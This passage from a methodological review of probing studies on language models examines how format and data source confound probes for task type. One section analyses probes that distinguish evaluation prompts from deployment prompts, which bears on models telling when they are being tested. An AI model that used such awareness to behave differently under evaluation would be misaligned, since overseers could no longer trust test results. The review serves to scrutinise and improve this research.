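Accuracy would also have fallen to chance if the model had used three different procedures. Suppose three sets of problems had identical formats, lengths and vocabulary and differed only in the reasoning they required. If each set were stored in its own file, regressing out the file name would still reduce accuracy to chance. Researchers therefore cannot use this regression to determine whether format or reasoning caused the original separation.

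Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the source may remove real signal, and suggest that future work remove only option count and response length. Even this would remove part of the label. Only abductive problems have two options, so removing option count puts the abductive mean exactly halfway between the other two. Response length is also a doubtful choice, because the model produces the response after the activation vector the probe reads. If the model reasoned differently about the three kinds of problem, its responses might differ in length as a result.

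The result for option count also looks wrong. A classifier given only the number of options could label every two-option problem abductive and every four-option problem deductive, which would get 500 of 750 right, or 67%. Sahoo and colleagues report 33.3%, which is chance. They also describe option count as an easily exploitable feature, which is probably true, but their reported figure doesn't support it.

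Format, vocabulary and topic remain a likely explanation for the 100% accuracy, since the three benchmarks look so different. A classifier trained on the problems' words would probably come close to 100% too, but the four steps did not include one. Any study that takes each task type from a single dataset, as this one does, cannot distinguish the kind of reasoning from the source. This does not show that format explains everything. Testing that would require variation within a source, and Sahoo and colleagues suggest comparing the different kinds of reasoning within LogiQA, their deductive benchmark.

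### Evaluation prompts in casual format

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated format from label by building prompts whose format usually goes with the other label. Its labels were evaluation (the prompt comes from a test of the model) and deployment (the prompt comes from someone using the model), rather than task types. Earlier studies had trained probes to tell these two apart, but their evaluation prompts looked like exam questions and their deployment prompts looked like chat messages.

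Devbunova crossed the two labels, evaluation and deployment, with two formats, benchmark and casual. The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are collections of exam questions and school mathematics problems. The evaluation prompts in casual format were the first turns of dialogues from MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning. The deployment prompts in casual format were first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chats with users. For the deployment prompts in benchmark format, Devbunova had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

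One probe was trained only on the usual contrast between benchmark-style evaluation and casual deployment. A second, "paired" probe was trained on prompts from all four cells. Both used the last token's activation vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Label and format | Source | Usual contrast | Paired training |
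|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe classified prompts almost entirely by format. It misclassified 94.5% of the rewritten deployment prompts and every casual evaluation prompt. Results at other layers were nearly the same.

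Two controls make it less likely that message length or formal tone explains the 94.5%. ShareGPT messages were much shorter than benchmark questions, with a median of 113 characters against 248, so Devbunova sampled them to match the benchmarks' lengths before training the probe. Devbunova also had the messages rewritten in an academic tone without changing their structure. The probe classified almost none of these as evaluation, so it was responding to layout, not formal language.

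### Did the paired probe learn the source corpora?

In Devbunova's paired data, every deployment prompt still comes from ShareGPT and every evaluation prompt from one of the other four datasets. Crossing the label with format removed format as a confound, but not source. The paired probe may therefore have learned to distinguish the sources, rather than the real difference between evaluation and deployment that Devbunova concludes it learned.

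The probe could have identified a prompt's data source in several ways. Rewriting a message as a multiple-choice question keeps its subject, and the subjects people raise with chatbots differ from those on exams. Devbunova rewrote only messages that suited a benchmark format, which reduces this difference but probably doesn't eliminate it. Within the benchmark format, DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the deployment prompts and none of the evaluation prompts, so its style alone could identify the label. Within the casual format, the MuTual turns are shorter than the ShareGPT messages because the length matching did not include them. The random split into training and test prompts could also have put a message in one set and its rewritten version in the other.

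Devbunova's results on safety benchmarks support this suspicion. AdvBench and HarmBench contain harmful requests that researchers use to test models, so they are evaluation prompts from sources the probe had not seen. The paired probe classified none of the 920 prompts as evaluation. It classified 100% of the first turns of MuTual dialogues as evaluation, although these also look like ordinary user requests and contain no sign of a test. The lack of such signs therefore does not by itself explain the result on the safety benchmarks.

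Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, reused Devbunova's four sets of prompts and had the models themselves classify the prompts as evaluations or not. The best of 32 model runs had an AUROC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova probed, scored 0.491, slightly worse than guessing.

Nayan and colleagues also trained probes on a different dataset and applied them to these prompts. In ten Gemma models, the best layer's AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75, and these figures are somewhat too high because the best layer was chosen on the test data. They used other models and a simpler kind of probe, so their results are only roughly comparable with Devbunova's. Still, probes that could not learn the sources of these prompts did far worse than the paired probe. A direct test would repeat the paired training with one evaluation source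 and one deployment source left out, then test the probe on those sources.

### What each remedy can rule out

Researchers have several ways to deal with confounds, and each covers only some of them.

| Remedy | What a good result rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text baseline | That the baseline's cues alone explain the accuracy | Text cues the baseline cannot extract |
| Matched pairs | Anything the paired prompts share | The words that differ between them |
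| Crossed design | The factors the researcher crossed | Any factor left uncrossed |
| Unseen source | Cues specific to the training sources | Cues common to all sources |
| Confound regression | Linear effects of measured confounds | Nonlinear effects and unmeasured confounds |

### Text baselines

A text baseline is a classifier trained on the prompts' words, or on an outside embedding of them, with the same folds as the probe. The usual choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts weighted toward rarer words. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, explains that such a simple model is useful because its weights show which words it relies on, and because a high score is no evidence of sophisticated inference if the simple model already scores close to 100%.

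*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compares probes for harmful requests with four text baselines: single words, words and word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone. The prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as the safe "How can I kill a Python process?" and the unsafe "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos always tested on a type of prompt absent from training. In four models, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best baseline, character sequences.

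On 2,474 prompts from other datasets, the probes' lead over the text baseline shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model. The size of such a lead can thus vary greatly with the choice of prompts. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

The choice of baseline also matters, because in most studies the prompt's text fully determines its task type, and a strong enough text classifier could always match the probe. If a probe beats a word-count baseline, the activation vectors make something linearly readable that word counts do not, such as word order or meaning. An outside embedding model is a harder baseline to beat because it also captures some meaning. On queries with misleading wording, Choo and colleagues' probes beat baselines that used word counts, word sequences and embeddings.

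A text baseline and a probe may rely on different cues even if they are equally accurate. The model could represent the task type itself even though the prompt's wording also reveals it. To test this, the researcher needs prompts whose wording does not reveal the task type.

### Matched pairs

The two prompts in a matched pair differ in task type and as little else as possible. One way to make a pair is to attach two different instructions to the same passage, such as "Translate this into French" and "Count the people mentioned here". The passage's topic, length and source are then the same for both task types, so the probe cannot use them to tell the types apart.

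The instruction still differs, and a probe could simply detect the word "French". Writing each instruction in many ways and testing on unfamiliar wordings makes this harder. A stricter version uses the same words in both prompts:

- "Translate the answer to this sum, 14 + 9, into French."
- "Translate this sum into French, not the answer: 14 + 9."

Both prompts mention a sum, an answer and French, but only the first needs a calculation. Such prompts take a lot of work to write, and a model may handle them differently from ordinary requests.

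Researchers who already have unmatched data sometimes discard prompts until the task types match on the confound. Snoek and colleagues found that this can inflate accuracy. They predicted people's sex from brain scans, with brain size as the confound, and discarded scans until brain size no longer correlated significantly with sex. This left 117 of 217 people in one analysis. Accuracy often rose, although matching on brain size should have made prediction harder.

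In one simulated dataset, chosen because the effect was especially large, discarding examples raised performance from 0.589 to 0.801 because the classifier had been wrong about 75% of the discarded examples but only 20% of those kept. Discarding examples also reduces the sample and narrows the range of cases on which the classifier trains, a more obvious drawback that *Confounds in neuroimaging* points out.

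If short arithmetic problems were both unusual in length and hard to recognise, discarding them to match prompt lengths would make arithmetic look more separable than it is. Writing new prompts of the missing lengths avoids this.

### Crossed designs

A crossed design pairs every task type with every format, topic or source. For example, four task types, three formats and five topics give 60 combinations, and ten prompts for each make 600. Format and topic then carry no information about the task type across the whole dataset.

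Researchers can also use the same prompts to test whether a probe relies on the task or the format. For example, they could train it on multiple-choice arithmetic and free-text translation, then test it on free-text arithmetic and multiple-choice translation.

| What the probe reads | Accuracy on the training combinations | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Task type only | 100% | 100% |
| Format only | 100% | 0% |
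| Both, with equal weight | 100% | About 50% |

Devbunova's first probe correctly classified 0% of the casual evaluation prompts and 5.5% of the rewritten deployment prompts, close to the result expected from a probe that detects only format.

A probe can fail this test even when the model's activations encode the task distinction. When format and task type always agree in the training data, the probe gives more weight to whichever is easier to read. Another direction in the same activations may still separate the task types, and training the probe on all combinations of format and task type can find it.

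That probe needs another check, because it could learn separate cues for each combination, such as answer letters followed by numbers for arithmetic in multiple-choice format. The researcher can leave out one format, train on the others and test on the missing one. If accuracy stays high whichever format is left out, the probe is using something that the formats share. Some combinations are hard to write naturally, such as a hotel booking as a multiple-choice question. The design also controls only the factors the researcher thought to include, which is why the source remained a problem in Devbunova's data.

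### Testing on an unseen source

Testing a probe on a whole data source that was left out of its training checks for many confounds at once, including ones nobody has identified. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, used this test on probes for learners' language proficiency. They had 6,049 essays in seven languages from nine collections, and each essay was rated on the European scale from beginner to advanced. The probes took embeddings from seven models as input.

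The probes' score was quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors most and is 1 for perfect agreement with the ratings and 0 for chance agreement. The probes averaged 0.587 when training and test essays came from the same nine collections, and 0.379 on a collection left out of training.

The probes outperformed a baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length by 0.141 on familiar collections, but by only 0.043 on unseen ones. Most of their advantage therefore did not carry over. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned properties of the collections, such as topic and language, because learners at different levels often write about different assigned topics.

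Part of the fall may have other causes. Almost all the essays in the Italian collection are from two neighbouring levels, and agreement scores tend to be lower when the true ratings vary little. Leaving out the Czech collection removes all the Czech essays, so the probe is tested on a new language as well as a new source. For task types, a new source may shift every score by the same amount, as moving to a later layer can, so AUROC is a safer measure than accuracy.

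Success on an unseen source is not conclusive either, because the new source may share the old one's cues. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trains probes on one set of sentences and tests them on 39 others. Accuracy was related to how similar the sets were in sentence length and vocabulary, so the paper also compares accuracies after removing the contribution of similarity. The same problem is likely when a researcher tests arithmetic probes on a second collection of school exercises.

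The test requires at least two sources for each task type. It can't be run on Sahoo and colleagues' data, because holding out LogiQA would leave no deductive problems for training.

### Regressing out confounds within folds

If a confound is measurable and only partly tied to the label, a researcher can try to subtract its effect from the activation vectors. Let $C$ be a table with one row per prompt, a column of ones, and one column for each confound, such as length. The regression estimates how each activation dimension depends on the confounds, using only the training prompts, and then corrects both sets:

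$$\hat\beta = (C_{\text{train}}^\top C_{\text{train}})^{-1} C_{\text{train}}^\top X_{\text{train}}, \qquad X_{\text{train}}' = X_{\text{train}} - C_{\text{train}}\hat\beta, \qquad X_{\text{test}}' = X_{\text{test}} - C_{\text{test}}\hat\beta.$$

Adding the confounds to the probe's inputs does not control for them. Snoek and colleagues explain that the probe can then use the confounds to predict the label, so its accuracy no longer shows what the activations contribute.

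Many brain studies had regressed out confounds once, on the whole dataset, before cross-validation. Snoek and colleagues found that this can push accuracy below chance. In simulations with 1,000 features of pure noise and a confound identical to the label, accuracy was 0%. When they ran the regression within each training fold instead, accuracy stayed at chance, as it should.

Regression on the whole dataset forces the corrected values in each class to average zero. Suppose there are five folds of equal size and the arithmetic prompts in the test fold average 0.8 in some dimension. Those in the other four folds must then average −0.2. The same happens in every dimension and for every class, so the probe learns class differences that are reversed in the test prompts. With many dimensions, these small reversals add up to consistently wrong predictions.

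On the brain scans, regression within folds lowered performance but left it above chance. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* also found that regression within folds gave a better estimate of performance on new data than regression on the whole dataset, though results were mixed when the new data differed in source and in their confounds. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* adds a check of whether a classifier can still predict the confound from the data after the correction. If a probe can still recover prompt length from the corrected vectors, the correction is incomplete. This can easily happen because the regression removes only linear effects.

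Even when done correctly, the regression removes real signal along with the confound. Suppose there are 100 arithmetic prompts, 80 multiple-choice and 20 free text, and 100 translation prompts with those numbers reversed. Along one dimension, arithmetic raises the value by $t$ and the multiple-choice format raises it by $f$.

The two task types then differ by $t + 0.6f$ on average, and the two formats differ by $f + 0.6t$. Regressing out format subtracts the whole format difference, including the $0.6t$ that is really due to the task. The remaining difference between the task types is

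$$t + 0.6f - 0.6\,(f + 0.6t) = 0.64\,t.$$

Removing the format effect has also removed 36% of the task effect. In general, if $r$ is the correlation between task type and format, a share $1 - r^2$ of the task difference remains.

| Multiple-choice among arithmetic / translation | Correlation $r$ | Task difference that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 80% / 20% | 0.6 | 64% |
| 95% / 5% | 0.9 | 19% |
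| 100% / 0% | 1 | 0% |

Confound regression is therefore safest when the design is already close to crossed. If accuracy stays high after the regression, there is evidence of a difference beyond the linear effects of the measured confounds. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the regression may have removed the confound or the task difference. In the last row, where Sahoo and colleagues' source variable belongs, no statistical correction can separate the confound from the task difference, so the researcher has to collect new prompts.

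## What studies of task types have found

Choo and colleagues come much closer to a crossed design than Sahoo and colleagues, who took each kind of reasoning from a single dataset. Choo and colleagues also have the most complete controls, although task type is still confounded with source in half of their training data.

### What a request needs

Choo and colleagues tested whether the last token's activation vector predicts three yes-or-no properties of a request:

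- **Source:** does the assistant need outside information?
- **Transformation:** does it have to process the information, for example by calculating, counting or ranking?
- **World Effect:** does the request ask for a change, such as a booking or a deletion?

A separate probe predicts each property, and the three predictions together give one of eight classes. Joint accuracy is the share of requests for which all three predictions are right, so guessing would score 12.5%.

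The probes were trained on 1,600 requests, 200 per class. Half came mostly from existing benchmarks, such as TriviaQA for simple facts and GSM8K for school mathematics, so each class in that half largely corresponds to its own source. GPT-5-mini wrote the other half in families of eight requests, with each family about one scenario.

| Outside information | Processing | Change | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
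| No | No | No | The note says the meeting is in room 4. Which room is it in? |
| No | Yes | No | A meeting starts at 2:40 and lasts 95 minutes. When does it end? |
| Yes | No | No | What is my next meeting? |
| Yes | Yes | No | How many meetings do I have this week? |
| No | No | Yes | Add a meeting with Ana on Friday at 3. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Add a 95-minute meeting at 2:40 and put the end time in the title. |
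| Yes | No | Yes | Book the first free slot with Ana. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Cancel my longest meeting this week. |

The families cross task type with topic, but not with wording. "How many" still suggests processing, and "cancel" still suggests a change.

Of the 920 requests in the main test, 320 came from new families on familiar topics, 400 came from five topics absent from the training families, and 200 came mainly from different benchmarks, such as MATH in place of GSM8K. A separate set of 220 requests had misleading wording. The table gives joint accuracy in percent. The last column shows how well each model did when asked to label the main test requests itself.

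| Classifier | Main test | Misleading requests | Model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 60.5 | 68.0 |
| Probe, Qwen 3 8B | 92.5 | 62.3 | 59.7 |
| Probe, Gemma 2 9B | 94.8 | 60.9 | 69.5 |
| Probe, Mistral 7B | 92.5 | 58.2 | 54.3 |
| Word counts | 83.3 | 38.6 | – |
| Word and character sequences | 86.0 | 35.9 | – |
| Outside sentence embedding | 84.1 | 37.3 | – |

On the main test, the text baselines score only 6.5 to 12 points below the probes, so wording explains much of the probes' success. The probes' lead is still substantial, as Llama's probes made 55 errors and the best text baseline made 129.

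The pooled score is weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar sources. If all 55 errors fell among the 200 requests from other benchmarks, accuracy on those requests would be only 72.5%. Those benchmarks also resemble the ones they replace, since trivia questions look much the same in any collection.

Choo and colleagues also report that the weight vectors of Llama's three probes are nearly perpendicular, with cosines between −0.03 and 0.02. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions would give similar values, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. The probes also come from different layers, and the same property can lie along different directions in different layers. Choo and colleagues rightly say that the cosines do not show that the three properties are independent.

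### Requests with misleading wording

Each misleading request suggests the wrong answer for one of the three properties. One states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests that answering requires checking live inventory, but the answer is in the request.

Here are the results for Llama on the property that the wording misrepresents.

| Property | Requests | Word counts | Outside embedding | Probe |
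|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 77 | 61% | 56% | 73% |
| Transformation | 70 | 44% | 56% | 67% |
| World Effect | 73 | 79% | 75% | 97% |

The probes beat the text baselines on all three properties, which is good evidence that the activation vectors contain information that those baselines can't extract. But the Transformation probe fell from 97% on the main test to 67%, so it must also rely heavily on wording. The 67% figure is based on only 70 requests, so its margin of error is about 11 points.

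The World Effect result was the most robust, but its labels are based on the literal verb. A probe can therefore match them by detecting verbs such as "book" or "delete", so its 97% score is weak evidence that the model represents consequences in the world.

The joint scores also fell because, in 41 of the 220 requests, Llama's probes got the misrepresented property right but missed at least one of the others. GPT-5 wrote these requests, whereas the training data came from benchmarks and smaller models, so a difference in style may explain some of the errors.

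### What the gap between probe and verbal answers shows

Choo and colleagues also gave each model the definitions of the three properties and four labelled examples, then asked it to classify the same 920 requests in words. The probes scored 25 to 38 points higher than these verbal answers. In Llama, only the probes got all three labels right for 29.6% of requests, and only the verbal answer did for 3.6%. Choo and colleagues call this pattern "structured but silent".

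The probes on the activation vectors were 26 points more accurate than Llama's verbal answers to this prompt, but much of that gap may come from training on the labels. The probes had 1,600 labelled examples, while the prompt had four. The best text baseline, which had the same 1,600 examples and no access to the model, beat Llama's verbal answers by 18 points. The comparison therefore does not show that Llama can already assign the labels correctly but fails to state them.

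The gap between the probe and the verbal answer is also largest where the labels follow special conventions. For Source, the probe reached 97% and the verbal answer 79%. Sending $250 to a named person is labeled as needing no outside information, although the payment goes through a bank. Asking who currently holds a post is labeled as needing it, even if the model can answer without looking it up. A probe can learn such conventions from hundreds of examples. For World Effect, where the rule is simple, the verbal answer reached 98% and the gap was 1.2 points.

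A fairer test would train the probe on the same few examples or fine-tune the model on all 1,600. Choo and colleagues note that other prompts or training might let the models express the labels, and that they did not test whether the models use this information to choose tools.

### Clusters of mathematical solutions

*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, by Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), looks for task types without labels. The researchers gave 3,800 problems from five mathematical sources to eight models from the Qwen, DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Mistral families, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They then looked for groups of solutions in four steps.

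1. The model writes a solution, and the researchers run the problem and solution through the model again.
2. For each recorded component of the model, they compute three numbers over the reasoning tokens. Two measure the average size of the activations. The third multiplies that size by the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the component's weights affect the probability of the written solution.
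3. They scale the combined list of numbers to length 1, reduce it to 20 dimensions and scale it again.
4. They run k-means separately for each of the 40 combinations of model and source, and choose between 5 and 12 clusters by the highest silhouette score.

The silhouettes averaged 0.204 and ranged from 0.123 to 0.323. They were higher than for random partitions, but k-means would produce that result even without real clusters. The number of clusters is also doubtful. For the competition problems in MATH, the silhouette was highest at five clusters for all eight models. Five was the smallest number allowed, so a search that included smaller numbers might have found fewer clusters.

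The clusters cut across topics. In MATH, none of the 40 clusters had more than 70% of its problems from one topic. One cluster contained problems from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory whose solutions all involved setting up equations, eliminating variables and solving what remained. Clusters made in the same way from the words of the solutions matched the topics more closely, with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.38, compared with 0.10 for clusters made from the activation measurements.

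However, the model's activation vectors could still be organised by topic, because the measurements keep only the size of each component's activations and discard their direction. The activations for two topics could point in opposite directions in the residual stream, where a linear probe would separate them perfectly, and still produce identical measurements. The low agreement with topic may therefore come from the choice of measurement.

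The evidence that the clusters reflect the solutions' approach comes from two later tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 labelled whether the five solutions nearest each cluster's centre shared a specific approach. They labelled 82% and 77% of the 225 clusters as doing so, compared with only 6% and 11% of 80 control groups made of random solutions from other clusters. But the clusters contain about 135 solutions on average, so the models saw only a small part of each, and solutions near a cluster's centre should resemble one another more than random ones do, whatever the clusters are based on. Having the models rate clusters made from the solutions' words would be a stronger control.

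In the other test, the researchers took 50 problems and either reworded each one or asked for a different method. Rewordings stayed in the original cluster 70% to 84% of the time in seven models and 48% in Mistral-7B. The requests for different methods fell into at least two clusters in 60% to 96% of problems.

These two rates are not directly comparable, because each problem had two or three method requests on average and any one of them could create a second cluster. Suppose each request were as likely as a rewording to leave the original cluster, independently of the others. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, where 72% of rewordings stayed in the original cluster, three requests would then land in at least two clusters about 63% of the time. The observed rate was 64%, so Qwen2.5-1.5B's result is little evidence of an effect of method. The evidence is much stronger for Ministral-8B, where 82% of rewordings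 stayed in the original cluster. The same calculation gives about 45%, but the observed rate was 94%.

The measurements thus change with the requested method in at least some models. Part of this change may be due to length, since listing every case takes more text than applying a formula, and averaging a gradient over more tokens tends to make it smaller because unrelated contributions partly cancel. Comparing methods using solutions of similar length would test this. So far, the study supports a link between approach and these activation measurements, but not the "not topic" part of its title.

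### Scientific topics and reasoning prompts

Topic differences appear in studies that keep the direction of the activation vectors. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied texts on six scientific topics in 11 language models. They found that the topics lie in low-dimensional subspaces and are linearly separable, more clearly in deeper layers. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, specifies 12 layers per model.

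The claim combines two tests: whether a few directions contain most of the variation, and whether a hyperplane divides the topics. Passing the first test makes the second more informative, because random labels are rarely separable when the texts far outnumber the dimensions kept. Strict separability is a yes-or-no property, so showing that it becomes "more pronounced" requires a graded measure, such as the margin or the number of topic pairs that separate.

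The labels are subjects rather than task types. A physics text and a biology text may both call for summarising, and the two could be told apart by vocabulary alone.

Saglam and colleagues also report clearer separation when a prompt includes an instruction to use structured reasoning, even if the rest of the text stays the same. If the test compares prompts with and without the instruction, a classifier can separate them by detecting the instruction itself. The instruction's words cannot explain the change if every topic receives the same instruction and the topics then move further apart. But the instruction also changes the last token and what the model is about to write, either of which could affect the separation.

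Saglam and colleagues trained a small nonlinear classifier on the last layer's vectors to detect harmful requests. The classifier substantially increased how often malicious requests were refused. This shows that the vectors are useful for monitoring, but a nonlinear classifier's success is not evidence of linear separability.

### Instruction tuning on more than 60 tasks

Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) studied which layers of a model change when it is trained on many tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on more than 60 language datasets in 12 groups, including translation, summarisation and sentiment, with ten instruction templates per dataset. They also fine-tuned a separate copy on each dataset.

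They then compared the multi-task model with each single-task model, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures whether two models arrange the same prompts in a similar way. If $Y$ and $Z$ are the two models' tables of activation vectors, with each column's mean subtracted, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(Y, Z) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top Z \rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F \, \lVert Z^\top Z \rVert_F},$$

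where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The value is 1 if the arrangements match up to rotation and overall scale.

The researchers divided the multi-task model's 32 layers into three groups. In layers 1 to 9, for many tasks, it resembled the single-task models less than the original Llama 2 did. They interpret this as a sign of general representations shared across tasks. Its similarity to the single-task models rose in layers 10 to 15, which they call transition layers, and stayed fairly high through the last layer. The original model's similarity to the single-task models generally fell with depth, especially for tasks such as translation and summarisation.

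CKA does not measure whether tasks are separable here, because Zhao and colleagues computed it for one task at a time and centring removes that task's mean vector. If fine-tuning moved all translation prompts by the same amount in the same direction, a probe could distinguish them more easily from summarisation prompts, but the CKA for translation would not change. The researchers also plotted the tasks together with t-SNE, and the groups looked more distinct in the multi-task model from the transition layers onward, although t-SNE plots can exaggerate clusters.

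Training length might also explain the low similarity in layers 1 to 9. The multi-task model trained for up to 100,000 steps and the single-task models for up to 10,000, so the multi-task model's early layers may have moved further from the starting point the models shared. The researchers could not identify transition layers on seven tasks left out of training. They studied only one model and acknowledge that others may behave differently.

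*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) used CKA to compare models' activation vectors with and without 19 system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation, and trained a linear probe to predict which of five categories a system prompt belonged to. In 14 models, probe accuracy was above 85% at every layer and averaged 97.8%, compared with 21% by chance. CKA stayed between 0.88 and 1 and fell only at particular layers. A probe can therefore predict the category from a layer's activations even when CKA barely changes, so the layers that Zhao and colleagues called "shared" may also distinguish tasks.

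The 97.8% result is weaker evidence about categories because the data paired each of the 19 system prompts with 100 queries. Under ordinary five-fold cross-validation, a probe could score well by recognising individual system prompts, as it can with shared templates.

### Worked examples and fine-tuning

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) compared worked examples in the prompt with fine-tuning as ways to prepare a model for exam questions. They used 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, covering 57 subjects, and read the last token's vector in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models.

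The clustering algorithm determines the number of clusters from the data. It estimates the density around each point from the distance to its 16th nearest neighbour and an estimate of the data's intrinsic dimension. It then finds peaks in density and merges two peaks if the dip between them could be due to chance.

With no examples, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between clusters and subjects stayed below 0.27. With five examples, it reached 0.82 in Llama 3 8B, 0.72 in Llama 3 70B and 0.63 in Mistral 7B. In 75 of the 77 clusters in layer 4 of Llama 3 8B, more than 80% of the questions came from one subject. Related subjects, such as medicine and biology, had neighbouring clusters.

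Doimo and colleagues conclude that examples help the model identify the subject earlier and more accurately. But each subject has only five examples to draw from, so all five-example prompts on a subject contain the same examples, possibly in a different order, and differ only in the final question. The clusters may reflect this shared text. Consistent with this, the ARI was lower with one or two examples, when prompts share less text. Using examples from a different subject would distinguish the two explanations, because the shared text would no longer match the question's subject. The result without examples better shows how far the questions themselves cluster by subject.

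The clusters changed abruptly around the middle of the network. In Llama 3 8B with examples in the prompt, the number of clusters fell from 60–70 to 10–20 after layer 16. In the fine-tuned version, the later clusters partly matched the answer letters A to D, with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of about 0.25. With examples instead of fine-tuning, this ARI stayed below 0.05, although the two versions answered with similar accuracy. Doimo and colleagues note that the answers could still be linearly separable. In Llama 3 70B the difference was smaller, with an ARI of about 0.45 after fine-tuning and 0.35 to 0.40 with examples.

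### Where the studies agree on depth

The relative depths in these studies range from 6% to 100%, but they refer to different things.

| Study | Label | What happens at this depth | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raimondi and Gabbrielli | Bloom level | Probe accuracy first reaches 90% | 6–32% |
| Doimo and colleagues | Exam subject, five examples | Clusters match subjects best | 9–16% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Task used in tuning | Similarity to single-task models rises | 31–47% |
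| Choo and colleagues | Needs of a request | Probe accuracy is highest | 22–100% |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Kind of reasoning, by dataset | Probe accuracy reaches 100% | 80% |

The choice of measure can account for much of this range. In Llama, Choo and colleagues found that validation accuracy peaked at layer 14 for Source, layer 7 for Transformation and layer 16 for World Effect. Applying Raimondi and Gabbrielli's 90% threshold to the same three curves would give layers 1, 1 and 5, lowering the relative depth from 22–50% to 3–16%.

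The best layer is also uncertain. The validation set had 160 requests, so one request changes accuracy by 0.6 points. Llama's best layer for Source beat several later layers by a single request. In Qwen, accuracy for Source rose from 155 correct at layer 30 to 159 at layer 36, the last layer. This result does not fit a rule that task types become clearest in the middle layers.

The studies agree more closely on when labels become readable. In Choo and colleagues' four models, probes reached 81% to 93% accuracy at layer 1, after a single attention step. The Bloom study also found high accuracy within the first third of each model, and the subject clusters appeared early too. All three results are consistent with much of the early signal coming from wording. Sahoo and colleagues, however, found accuracy near chance in the early layers. Their labels are unlikely to have been harder to read,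 since their datasets differ visibly in format. Differences in preprocessing or probe training may be responsible.

Some studies also find that task information becomes less prominent as the model prepares its output. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) predicted activation vectors from the task, the current token and the model's output scores. In a transformer with a few layers, the task's unique share of the explained variation was 3% to 5% in layers 0 and 1, about 70% in layers 2 and 3, and 42% by layer 5. The output scores explained increasing amounts of the variation in later layers. The drop in the task's share is compatible with other studies in which probe accuracy stays level across layers, because a probe can still identify the task accurately when the task explains less of the variation.

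Comparing labels within one study is safer than comparing them across studies, because the prompts, models and probes are the same. Even then, Bouwens found that the order of 16 categories depended on preprocessing. In all four models Choo and colleagues tested, Transformation became readable at an earlier layer than Source. Validation accuracy for Transformation first passed 97% at layer 5 in Llama, 9 in Qwen, 4 in Gemma and 6 in Mistral. Source passed 97% at about layer 14 in three models and only after layer 26 in Qwen.

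This order could mean that models compute the need for processing first, but words such as "how many" and "largest" might also make Transformation easier to read early. Llama's Transformation probe came from layer 7 and did worst of the three on misleading requests, which supports the second explanation. Testing probes from every layer on those requests would show whether later layers depend less on such words. Choo and colleagues chose their layers on ordinary requests, where an early layer that relies on wording can score just as well.

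## From separable to used by the model

A probe's held-out accuracy cannot show whether later layers use the difference it detects. Experiments that change the vectors during a run show that some differences between tasks affect what a model does. However, the directions and components that separate tasks best often do not have the largest effect.

### The argument step by step

The usual argument from a probe's accuracy to a claim about the model has four premises and a conclusion.

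| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. A probe classifies new prompts above chance | Held-out accuracy with related prompts in one fold, compared with shuffled labels |
| 2. Surface features do not explain the accuracy | Text baselines, a crossed design, sources absent from training |
| 3. The model's processing made the distinction readable | Higher accuracy than probes on averaged token embeddings and on an untrained network |
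| 4. Later layers act on the distinction | A change in the output when the researcher changes the vectors along it |
| 5. So the model processes the task types differently | Components that matter for one task type and not for another |

An arithmetic prompt and a translation prompt lead to different outputs, so some difference between their vectors must affect the output. Step 4 is the narrower claim that the difference the probe detects has such an effect. This could be false, because the probe could be detecting punctuation while the model uses the verb.

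An argument can fail at step 2 and still pass step 4. For example, a probe meant to detect task type may instead detect the multiple-choice format. Later layers may well use that format, because it determines whether the answer should be a letter, but the conclusion would then be about format rather than task type.

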